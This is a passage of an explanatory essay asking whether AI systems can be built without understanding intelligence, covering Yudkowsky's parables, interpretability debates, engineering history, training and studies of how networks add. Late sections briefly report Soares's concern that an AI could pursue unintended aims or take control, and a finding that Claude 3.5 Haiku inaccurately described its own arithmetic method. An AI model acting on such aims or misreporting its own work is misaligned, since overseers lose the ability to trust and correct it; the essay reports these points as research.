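It even identifies what the program can safely leave out, which a copyist doesn't know according to premise 2. Once the program has calculated that exchanging pawns loses no material at worst, and has found one reply that makes the queen's capture lose six points, it can skip every other reply to that capture because none of them can change its choice. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million final positions. With the moves in the best possible order, this shortcut reduces the number to 2,449, and the program still finds a move of the same value. A designer who had only the word "prudent" to work from couldn't tell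 which replies to skip.

Yudkowsky's other two examples are Bayes's theorem and conditional independence, and a burglar alarm illustrates both. Suppose that burglars break in on one night in 1,000 and a small earthquake happens on one night in 500, independently of each other. The alarm sounds whenever either happens and at no other time, so it sounds on about three nights in 1,000. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

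P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

The vertical bar means "given". A burglary always sets off the alarm, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 1 × 0.001 ÷ 0.003, or about one third. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, which would have set off the alarm anyway, the probability of a burglary falls back to one in 1,000.

Two things are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once we know the third, learning about one gives us no more information about the other. If a neighbour phones only because she hears a burglar alarm, her call gives no further evidence about burglars to an owner who can already hear it. By contrast, burglaries and earthquakes, which can both set off the alarm, are independent until it sounds, and after that, evidence for one is evidence against the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how a program can keep track of such relations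 in a network of causes.

Earlier researchers had tried to capture the owner's change of mind in logic. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows, so a program that had concluded "burglar" could not retract that conclusion. Researchers wrote dozens of modified logics to get around this, which Yudkowsky describes as patches on patches. He says Pearl's networks make it possible to explain exactly why ordinary logic was the wrong tool.

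He doesn't claim that these explanations are complete. After giving Bayes's theorem, he asks where the hypotheses come from and what a hypothesis is, given that no atom is a hypothesis. The theorem replaces the box labelled "evidence" with a calculation that contains smaller unexplained boxes. This is still progress, because someone can build the part that does the calculation.

### The people who couldn't add

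Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes engineers who lack such a principle. They belong to a people who evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators store sums that experts typed in, for starting numbers from zero to 100. If someone enters 200 plus 200, the calculator shows an error. Some philosophers conclude that machines only simulate addition, and the best experts think machines will need at least a century to add as well as a twelve-year-old.

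People propose different ways to build a machine that can add. One person wants to store more facts, and another wants the machine to learn by watching apples or reading sums on the web. Others would evolve an adding machine, wait for computers as powerful as the brain, scan a brain, or train a neural network without ever finding out how it adds. One pessimist thinks the problem is too hard for humans, and another thinks addition needs quantum physics.

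Addition shows why storing more facts is hopeless. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers from zero to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Going up to 200 takes about four times as many, and covering all numbers of up to ten digits would take 10²⁰. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The table's domain of agreement is limited to the sums somebody has typed in. Because the school method captures the underlying principle, it gives the right answer for numbers of any length, including sums nobody has tried.

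Nobody in the parable notices that the confusion is in their own minds, not in the numbers. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the same mistake about intelligence.

The parable depends on our already knowing that addition has a short rule, but intelligence might not have one. Hanson raised this possibility in reply to Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), saying that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. He added that the record of past insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether short insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to his later book with Nate Soares, still maintains that intelligence is understandable in principle, partly because claims that something is beyond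 understanding have a poor record in science.

A real project had tried something like the first proposal. Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a large store of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about it in a public debate in 2011. Hanson found it impressive, though he didn't expect it to replace people soon, and suggested that it might simply not know enough yet. Yudkowsky replied that the accumulated knowledge was supposed to make the system take off, and it hadn't. Its record fits the parable, but it is also what we would expect if Hanson were right and intelligence needed far more detail than anyone had typed in. (A defender of the lookup table could have said the same after the first 10,000 sums.)

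### How much a resemblance is worth

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Yudkowsky criticizes designers who expect a neural network to think because it is parallel and complicated like a brain. He calls this "science by voodoo doll". He says the units in such a network resemble real neurons about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He adds that earthworms also have neurons, and that two things that share one property need not share another.

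A commenter objected that a shared property is still some evidence of further similarity. If two things match in one respect, the simplest hypothesis is that they match in all, so by Occam's razor it deserves more weight than any particular hypothesis on which they differ. This is true, but there are vastly more ways to differ than to match, and the commenter accepted that the ways to differ are together more probable. For example, biologists have described more than a million animal species, nearly all with neurons, and only one does algebra. Having neurons may be close to necessary for an animal to do algebra, but it is almost no evidence that the animal can.

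Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was only recommending better analogies, ones in which the shared features are fundamental. He also warned that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a similarity of causes to someone who knows the right abstractions. The two may disagree less than it seems. In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky accepts that a person who crossed a river on a fallen log can expect another log to work, and he lists what makes an analogy weaker, such as complicated machinery or a shallow understanding of it. But identifying the fundamental features requires some knowledge of how the thing works, which the people he criticises lack.

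He suggests testing such arguments by asking how shocked we would be entitled to feel if the prediction failed. Astronomers could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars. But someone who expected house prices to rise next year because they had risen for twenty years would have no right to be shocked if they didn't. Inventors whose wing-flapping machines stayed on the ground had similarly little reason to be shocked.

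Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers calculated that their aircraft would fly, and he is fairly confident that the calculation didn't mention birds. They had watched birds and got ideas about steering from them, but for the calculation they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 small wings, because the published figures had proved unreliable. This supports his case against relying on analogy, but it also shows how little theory a designer may need. The Wrights' formula relied on measured numbers, much like the tyre engineer's empirical model, and mathematicians were still working out why wings produce lift.

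The brain can be a good source of ideas for AI, but likeness to a brain is a poor reason to expect a design to work. Stanford HAI's *The Intertwined Quest for Understanding Biological Intelligence and Creating Artificial Intelligence* reports that the brain directly inspired critical ingredients of convolutional networks, which became the dominant design in computer vision. But according to Stanford's *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*, computer scientists didn't care whether their networks were biologically plausible and changed them in whatever way improved performance.

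Several readers complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since serious researchers used small networks to process data and didn't expect them to wake up. He named one project, Artificial Development, which had received millions of dollars, and said this kind of thinking had been popular in the 1980s. He also said he respected researchers who knew what their training methods were good for, and those who modelled real neurons to understand them. His criticism is therefore much narrower, and wouldn't apply to someone with a better argument for the same network.

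### Whether a design must fail if nobody understands it

The argument so far is that likeness to a brain gives us little reason to expect an AI design to succeed. Yudkowsky often goes further and claims that a design will fail if its maker doesn't understand it. He puts this most bluntly in *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008): "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't."

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Having no reason to think a door is unlocked isn't a reason to think it's locked. To predict failure, Yudkowsky also needs working designs to be rare among those people might choose without understanding. He seems to believe this, since he compares such designers to someone shooting blindfolded at a distant target.

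The chance of finding a design that works depends on the number of tries. If one design in a million works and someone picks designs at random, a single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in a million tries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Feedback matters even more. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, and someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, sixty tries are enough, even for someone who doesn't know how locks work. Yudkowsky worries that AI designers lack this kind of partial feedback. A designer can trace the fault in a circuit that outputs 5 for 2 + 2, but when a huge network fails to be intelligent, a designer who relied on its likeness to a brain can't tell which step went wrong.

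He doesn't hold the claim about outcomes without exceptions. Straight after the blunt sentence he says that it needs caveats, for example that nobody can be sure a search will succeed before running it. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he lists five ways in which people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Match the brain's computing power and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
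2. Wait for the internet to become complex enough.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an intelligence, as natural selection did.

He concedes that the fourth and fifth will eventually work, given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He made a similar concession about emulation in the 2008 comments. These two methods reproduce the causes of human intelligence, or the process that created them, without anyone having to identify those causes. The second and third reproduce something that only accompanies intelligence. The first does too if its algorithms share only their name and speed with a brain, but if those algorithms can find a working design from feedback, it belongs with the fifth. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) praises *Artificial Addition* but says it has aged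 "not so well", because several approaches it mocked resemble what later succeeded.

A more defensible version of the claim is that people who don't know why their design should work ought to expect any given attempt to fail. Because this is advice about how confident to be, a few lucky successes wouldn't refute it, but regular success by people who don't understand their designs would count against it.

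"Work" can also mean more than "be intelligent". In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recounts telling a man who wanted to build AI without understanding it that, even if the man succeeded, he couldn't predict that the result would do anything good. This is again a claim about evidence, and it doesn't depend on the design failing. A machine that was intelligent for reasons nobody understood would be a counterexample to the claim that such designs fail, but its makers would still lack grounds for trusting it in conditions they hadn't tried.

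### A car with legs underneath

The spare-parts car fails as soon as somebody tries to drive it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a more deceptive car in a comment on David Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022). Krueger questioned the popularity of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides. He argued that if we can learn to understand AI systems that well, it may be better to build understandable ones from the start. He suggested, by analogy, that fixing a broken car could be easier than making a working elephant safe to ride.

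Wentworth replied that we have two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises, not a broken car. He then changed the comparison to the car in the Stone Age cartoon *The Flintstones*. The people inside move it by running along the ground, and it only looks like a car if we hide their legs.

The car stands for methods that many people think are more transparent than deep learning, such as logic and causal networks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth gives an example in Pearl's style. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model seem clear, but the program never uses them. If we replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, it does the same calculations, and the same mathematics could describe how exercise and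 room temperature affect someone's sleep. The person reading the labels connects them to the world, so the understanding comes from that person, just as the car's motion comes from the legs under it.

Yudkowsky's list of real explanations includes Pearl's networks, but the burglar alarm network passes only part of the test. With the labels scrambled, the probability still rises to one third and falls back to one in 1,000, so the reasoning about causes is in the program. But the program can't detect a burglar or an earthquake, so someone has to tell it which has happened. The chess program needs much less help because the rules of the game fully define what a knight is, although human players did supply the values of the pieces.

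Unlike the spare-parts car, Wentworth's car moves, because the people inside push it along with their legs. A buyer could take it for a test drive and be satisfied. More driving with people inside won't reveal the missing engine, but sending the car off empty will. The equivalent test for an AI program is to scramble its labels or give it raw input that nobody has sorted into categories. The calculators in *Artificial Addition* also rely on human work, since experts worked out their sums. They are still useful up to 100, but it is a mistake to count the experts' work as the machine's.

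The argument has limits. A commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that a model with five unlabelled parts is much easier to understand than one with 5,000, so the title is too strong. Krueger objected that much interpretability research is about how a system uses its concepts, which can be studied without settling what they refer to. Wentworth partly agreed, but answered that knowing how a system's modules fit together is of limited use if we don't know what the signals between them mean.

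Wentworth thinks we should study the elephant mainly to learn the mechanics and chemistry we would need to build an engine. Krueger replied that this makes interpretability harder, because we would have to use its tools to discover principles that nobody yet knows. Wentworth's plan works only if the trained network contains such principles in a form that people can extract.

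## The case that partial understanding is enough

Wentworth wants to find the principles first and build the engine afterwards. Engineers have often worked in the opposite order, and some of Yudkowsky's readers thought AI builders could too. In a 2008 comment on *Dreams of AI Design*, one reader agreed that builders need to know broadly what intelligence is, but compared it to an economy. Economists understand an economy's general principles without grasping its details, and markets function even though no buyer or seller understands the whole. Perhaps a similarly general understanding would be enough to build an intelligent system.

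Markets are better evidence for a slightly different claim, that a system nobody understands can work if it develops under constant feedback. Market economies grew as people kept the arrangements that made money and dropped the ones that lost it, rather than being designed from economists' principles.

Evolution is a stronger example. Animals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over more than 500 million years this process turned simple nerve nets into human brains. Intelligence can therefore arise without a designer who understands it, and Yudkowsky never denied this. But people who want to build intelligence this century need a much faster process.

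### Engines and balloons that came before their theory

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of such engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen did know some of the physics, since experimenters had shown in the previous century that air presses on everything and will push a piston into a cylinder when the steam inside condenses.

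That was enough to make the engine work, but it gave no idea of how well an engine *could* work. Carnot's analysis leads to an upper limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

limit = 1 − (temperature of the cold part ÷ temperature of the hot part),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 373 kelvin (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 kelvin, the limit is about 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed about half of one per cent, and he had no way to calculate how much room for improvement was left.

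Engineers improved steam engines before they had the laws of thermodynamics. From 1811 a monthly bulletin in Cornwall, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, published how much work the local mines' pumping engines did for each bushel of coal, so engineers could see whose engine was best and copy it. By the early 1840s the average engine did roughly three times as much work per bushel.

One of Yudkowsky's critics gives the example of the Montgolfier brothers, whose balloons flew even though the brothers wrongly thought that smoke, rather than heat, made them rise. Two men flew over Paris in one of these balloons on 21 November 1783. Ten days later, Jacques Charles used a better theory to fly a better balloon. He filled it with hydrogen because chemists had measured how light the gas was. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts about four times as much as a cubic metre of air at 100 °C, and Charles stayed up for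 two hours, compared with 25 minutes for the first crew.

### What the Wright brothers understood

Both sides of the argument claim the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky stresses that they calculated, and his critics stress that they experimented without much theory. The brothers did both, and it helps to look at the calculation. They used a formula for lift that other people had worked out:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C.

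Here k is a constant for air, and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. But the brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They concluded from their glides that k was nearer 0.0033, and that autumn they built their wind tunnel to measure C for themselves.

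The brothers' 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. If C is 0.5, the corrected value of k gives a take-off speed of about 30 miles per hour. The old value gives 24, but at that speed the wings would have lifted only about 500 pounds. The brothers also treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a circle, so they could use their measurements to design propellers too.

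The Wright brothers did not know why a curved wing produces lift. Martin Kutta published part of the answer in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski another part in 1906, but designers could not calculate the lift of a whole wing until Ludwig Prandtl published his theory in 1918. Early designs suffered without this theory. Tests on small models in slow air make thin wings look better than they are at full size, so most designers kept to thin wings until the First World War. The 1903 aeroplane was also unstable and pitched up and down on all its flights.

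It is harder to say how much the Wright brothers owed to birds. In a 2023 discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, one commenter argued that they copied their method of steering, twisting the wings, directly from birds and with almost no aerodynamics. O'Reilly's *The Wright Brothers Versus the Wrong Brothers* traces it to Wilbur Wright idly twisting a long cardboard box that had held a bicycle inner tube. The two accounts are compatible. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards right themselves by twisting their wingtips, and twisting the box gave him a way to build a wing that did the same. The brothers then tested the idea on a kite.

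The choice of analogy also seems to have affected what people tried. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the Wrights drew on soaring birds and bicycles and built a light machine that could tilt, while their rivals thought of cars and built heavy machines with powerful engines. The brothers' reasons for confidence, however, came from the kite and the wind tunnel.

The Wrights therefore understood part of the underlying principle, and a good deal more than the builder in the breaker's yard did. They knew which quantities mattered and could predict how a larger wing would behave, but they couldn't explain the regularity they relied on.

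Flight also supports Rapaport's point that there may be more than one way to reach a goal. Hot-air balloons, rockets and helicopters all fly, and the essay *Forking Path* points out that none of them works much like a bird. This counts against Yudkowsky's assumption that working designs are rare among those that people might try.

### How training replaces design knowledge

Engineers who train a neural network don't write the rules by which it produces its answers. They choose an *architecture*, which is a form of calculation with many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. They choose an *objective*, usually a measure of error called the *loss*, and they supply data. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then adjusts the parameters. For each parameter w, it works out how steeply the loss rises as w increases, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

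new w = old w − η × slope of the loss,

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the engineers test the result and keep the versions that do best.

The people in *Artificial Addition* could have used this method. Suppose they choose the formula ax + by for combining two numbers x and y, start with a and b at zero, and supply two examples, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5. The loss is the square of the error, and η is 0.01. On the first example the formula gives 0 instead of 5, so gradient descent raises a to 0.2 and b to 0.3. The second example raises them to 0.512 and 0.378. After a hundred passes through both examples, a and b are each within 0.0001 of 1, and the formula's result for 200 + 200 is within 0.01 of 400.

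The machine's success at addition depended partly on its designers' choice of formula, even though nobody told it what addition is. If they had chosen ax + by + c, the same training would still have fitted both examples perfectly, with a and b at about 0.926 and c at about 0.37, but the formula would give 371 for 200 + 200. This happens because both examples add up to 5, so the constant c can supply part of the answer. Adding a third example, 1 + 1 = 2, would fix the error.

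Training therefore reduces what the designers need to know, but they still need a suitable formula, varied examples and a test outside those examples, such as 200 + 200. They also have to recognise a right answer, which these designers can do because they can add in their heads.

A large language model has billions of parameters, and its basic objective is to predict text. The essay *Do we understand how neural networks* describes gradient descent as a search. Its author knows what problem the search had to solve and that it found some solution, but has almost no idea what in the trained network lets it write a poem. A commenter in the 2012 thread *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* had already told Yudkowsky's readers that people can build things they don't understand, because machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods but that nobody understands.

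Some of the missing design knowledge comes from the data. People wrote most of the text, and it records a great deal of what they know about the world and about reasoning. Some comes from research on architectures. One commenter pointed out that networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer didn't scale well, and that researchers had to find better structures. Researchers have also measured regularities much like the Wrights' figures for lift. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training uses more computing power, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase.

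That curve predicts the average error in guessing text, but not which abilities a model will have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this "creation without understanding", though it notes that the phrase exaggerates. Each artificial neuron follows simple mathematical rules, but it is hard to predict what a network of them will be able to do as it grows.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants from the network. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the view that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works, and stresses the importance of the scientific methods around it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts that a network can usefully predict an experiment's result when nobody can explain how, but holds that deep scientific understanding requires more than prediction. A pharmaceutical company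 might be satisfied with the prediction, but it might need to understand the network better before using it on an unfamiliar kind of molecule.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have usually gone wrong by building too much of their own understanding into their systems. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looks back over seventy years of research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge of the subject helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computing power, such as search or learning, overtakes it. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' own insights matter less than they had hoped.

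In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Many researchers had hoped to win by giving a program a human understanding of chess.

Yet Yudkowsky uses chess search as an example of real understanding. He and Sutton can both be right because they have different subjects in mind. Deep Blue's designers understood search very well, but they needed to understand less about how a grandmaster thinks. Sutton's lesson is therefore compatible with a weak version of premise 2. Someone still has to know what can safely be left out, but that knowledge may be about search and learning in general, and may not include most of what people know about the task.

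The lesson has exceptions, such as convolutional networks, which look for the same features in every part of a picture. Their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears, and this helped a great deal. The lesson also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper, as it did throughout the period Sutton describes.

### What trained systems can now do

The strongest evidence that partial understanding is enough is what recent systems can do. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a new Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra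 scored 98 per cent on this set. The two scores come from different problem sets, but the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise that large.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments. The foundation reported that the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. All these scores come from environments that are not fully public.

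Astra's result depended heavily on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the results show that people who can't fully explain their networks have improved them repeatedly, at more than one company. Luck is a much less likely explanation for that than for a single success.

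### Whether Yudkowsky was wrong

In 2023, readers argued about whether the success of neural networks had refuted Yudkowsky's posts. His critics read him as having expected networks to fail. In 2008 he had mocked people who still presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, and said he was no fan of neurons. He also listed five ways to build AI without understanding it, but said only two of them, duplicating a brain and repeating evolution, would eventually work. One critic went through lines like these and asked how likely someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have been to write each one.

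Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had rejected only the inference from neural networks' likeness to the brain. They pointed to his reply to an imagined enthusiast who says that neural networks solve problems and nobody knows how. He doesn't deny that they solve problems, but says that not knowing how is bad. He had also written that thirty years without success didn't support any particular conclusion about neural networks. In a 2008 book chapter, he said that they had grown more powerful over decades, and described a nightmare in which researchers are left with powerful techniques that can't be used to build safe AI.

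The chapter is good evidence that he took the danger of powerful, opaque systems seriously, but weaker evidence that he expected general AI to come from neural networks. Some defenders suggested he might have foreseen this and kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. A critic replied that he could have published a coded prediction and revealed it later, and that nobody should get credit for a forecast no one can check.

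Another defender noted that gradient descent does most of the building, and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power because it doesn't start from an understanding of intelligence. This fits the claim that building without understanding is inefficient. But Yudkowsky went further in his bluntest sentence, saying that a design would fail if he didn't know it would work. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Failure By Affective Analogy* observed that finishing a proof doesn't change the design, so the sentence must mean that an unproven design has a negligible chance of working.

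The defenders seem right about the logic of the posts, but the critics seem right that the posts have done badly as a forecast. Someone who had relied on them to place bets in 2008 would have bet against neural networks and lost.

### Capability without a science of minds

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepts that engineers can reach great capability without understanding, and thinks this is why such capability is dangerous. In a 2023 essay he wrote that AI used to be a science whose researchers looked for a working theory of cognition and didn't find one. Engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He expects this to remain the fastest way to make systems more powerful, though it reveals little about how they work.

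Soares mainly worries that training may produce a system that pursues something other than what its makers wanted. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, yet people ended up wanting ice cream. Several commenters thought evolution was a poor guide to neural networks, partly because it shaped the brain's learning process and didn't train each brain directly. Others said he hadn't argued rigorously for his expectation that powerful AI would have harmful aims.

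Another of his arguments depends less on evolution. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse power as a dictator, so it makes him mock dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but his neighbours are watching and can still remove him, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with a real army. Similarly, engineers can't safely find out what an AI system would do with a real chance to take control by giving it one. This is premise 3 again, applied to a case where the most important test is one nobody should run.

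Steam engineers also had failures they couldn't predict. Boilers on American steamboats burst so often that Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. But engineers learned from the explosions, because each one destroyed a single boat and they could improve the others. Trial and error can make up for a missing theory only while the errors are survivable. If Soares is right about how much damage a powerful AI system could do, partial understanding would let engineers build one but not use it safely.

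Some readers thought Soares asked for too much. One said the essay sounded like a complaint that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another argued that engineers might show that a network behaves well without understanding its algorithms in detail, much as they establish other large-scale properties. A reader who agreed with Soares answered that machine learning is closer to ancient cookery and medicine than to modern chemistry, because its practitioners have collected useful rules but can't predict what a new system will be able to do.

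Soares recommends other routes to a good future, such as uploading (running human minds on computers), which would require something like whole-brain emulation. A commenter objected that nobody is likely to produce a working emulation without learning much more about how brains work, and that this knowledge would make AI more powerful before an emulation worked. If so, Soares's preferred route would also depend on understanding that nobody has yet.

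### Whether the mechanism is already known

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) objects to the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. People designed and built these networks, so they know how they are structured, what they are for, and that they are trained to match inputs to target outputs. Pendulums and databases can also behave in ways nobody predicts or controls, and experts still know how they work. Guest and colleagues argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims, and that talk of mystery helps sell AI. An article in Communications of the ACM also disputes the claim that nobody understands how large AI models work.

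A network contains no unknown ingredient, and anyone with its parameters can calculate every step that leads to an answer. But knowing the parts may not tell us what a combination of them does, as even a very small network can show.

Suppose a unit multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. No single unit of this kind can switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off when both are 0 or both are 1. It stays off for two zeros only if t is at least zero, and it switches on for either input alone only if each weight is greater than t. The two weights together are then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. Three units can do the task if one switches on when at least one input is 1, another switches on when both are, and the third switches on only when the first is on and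 the second is off.

Someone who understood one unit perfectly would still have to work out what the three units do together. A large network has billions of parameters, and training sets their values. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding such a system: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Guest and colleagues describe knowledge of the task and the parts, but most researchers who call networks poorly understood are referring to the algorithm.

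The algorithm matters to anyone who relies on the system. A chess player who knows that an opposing program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four, but knowing only that the program plays chess and runs on a particular chip doesn't help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, builders who don't know a network's algorithm could still learn it, and the network could contain a principle that nobody put there on purpose.

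## Whether trained networks learn principles or surface behaviour

Newcomen's engine obeyed the laws of thermodynamics long before anyone wrote them down. A neural network may likewise work by a principle that its trainers don't know, or it may have learned only shortcuts that work on examples like its training data.

Researchers can study a trained network more thoroughly than a living brain, because they can record every unit, change any parameter and run the network again from the same starting point. Most of their experiments use tasks with a known underlying principle, such as the rules of addition, the layout of a city's streets or the law of gravity, so they can tell whether the network has learned it.

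### Addition on a clock face

Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this *modular addition*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the networks trained on about 30 per cent of them. They received each number as an arbitrary symbol.

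At first, a network memorised the sums it was trained on and got other sums wrong. Much later in training, it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's parameters that it was turning numbers into angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, which we can follow by hand on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, we start from angles of 240° and 210° and write down the cosine and sine of each:

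cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.866
cos 210° = −0.866, sin 210° = −0.5

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite, scores −1.

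With 113 hours on the clock, a single dial would give the neighbours of the right answer a score of 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. On our 12-hour clock, a second dial that turns 150° for each hour brings the right answer's total to 2, while no wrong answer gets more than 1. When Nanda and colleagues removed the dials from the network's calculation, its answers became much worse, but removing everything else did no harm.

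No one programmed angles into the network, so the principle came from training, but its reach is modest. The network has no symbol for 200, so it can't add 200 and 200 any more than the calculators in *Artificial Addition* could. A table of all 12,769 sums would have the same domain of agreement, but the network correctly filled in 70 per cent of that table without being trained on those entries.

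Someone who looked only at the test scores while the principle was forming would also have concluded that the network had learned nothing general. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the gradual formation of the trigonometric method, and a cleanup in which the memorised answers fade. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts responsible for the later success appear before the errors on unseen sums drop sharply. The errors stay high until then because noise from the memorised answers interferes with the general method.

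Other networks compute the same answers by somewhat different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods, which researchers call the clock and the pizza, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that one network can run several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks have learned the same thing depends on how abstractly we describe their methods.

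### How language models add

Language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text, and the methods they learn can be untidy. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer. Another produced the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find out what it does.

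In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues count this as a sign that the model relies on heuristics instead of the proper algorithm. But an estimate and a last digit can together give an exact answer. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. Anthropic's researchers also found the last-digit path at work in different contexts, such as working out the year in which a journal published a particular volume. A model that had only memorised worksheets would not be expected to use the same path there.

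Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a similar arrangement, which they call a "bag of heuristics", in several openly available models. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), describes neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or an answer with a certain ending. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest score because more neurons raise it. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum, the model tended to get that sum wrong.

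This doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Two numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a sum ending in 5, however long they are, so the partial rules are more than surface behaviour. But the rough size and last digit of a sum don't determine its middle digits, and getting those right in a long sum requires a systematic way of carrying.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a test in which seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added random numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini that could write and run a program. Most of the systems made some mistakes even at 20 digits.

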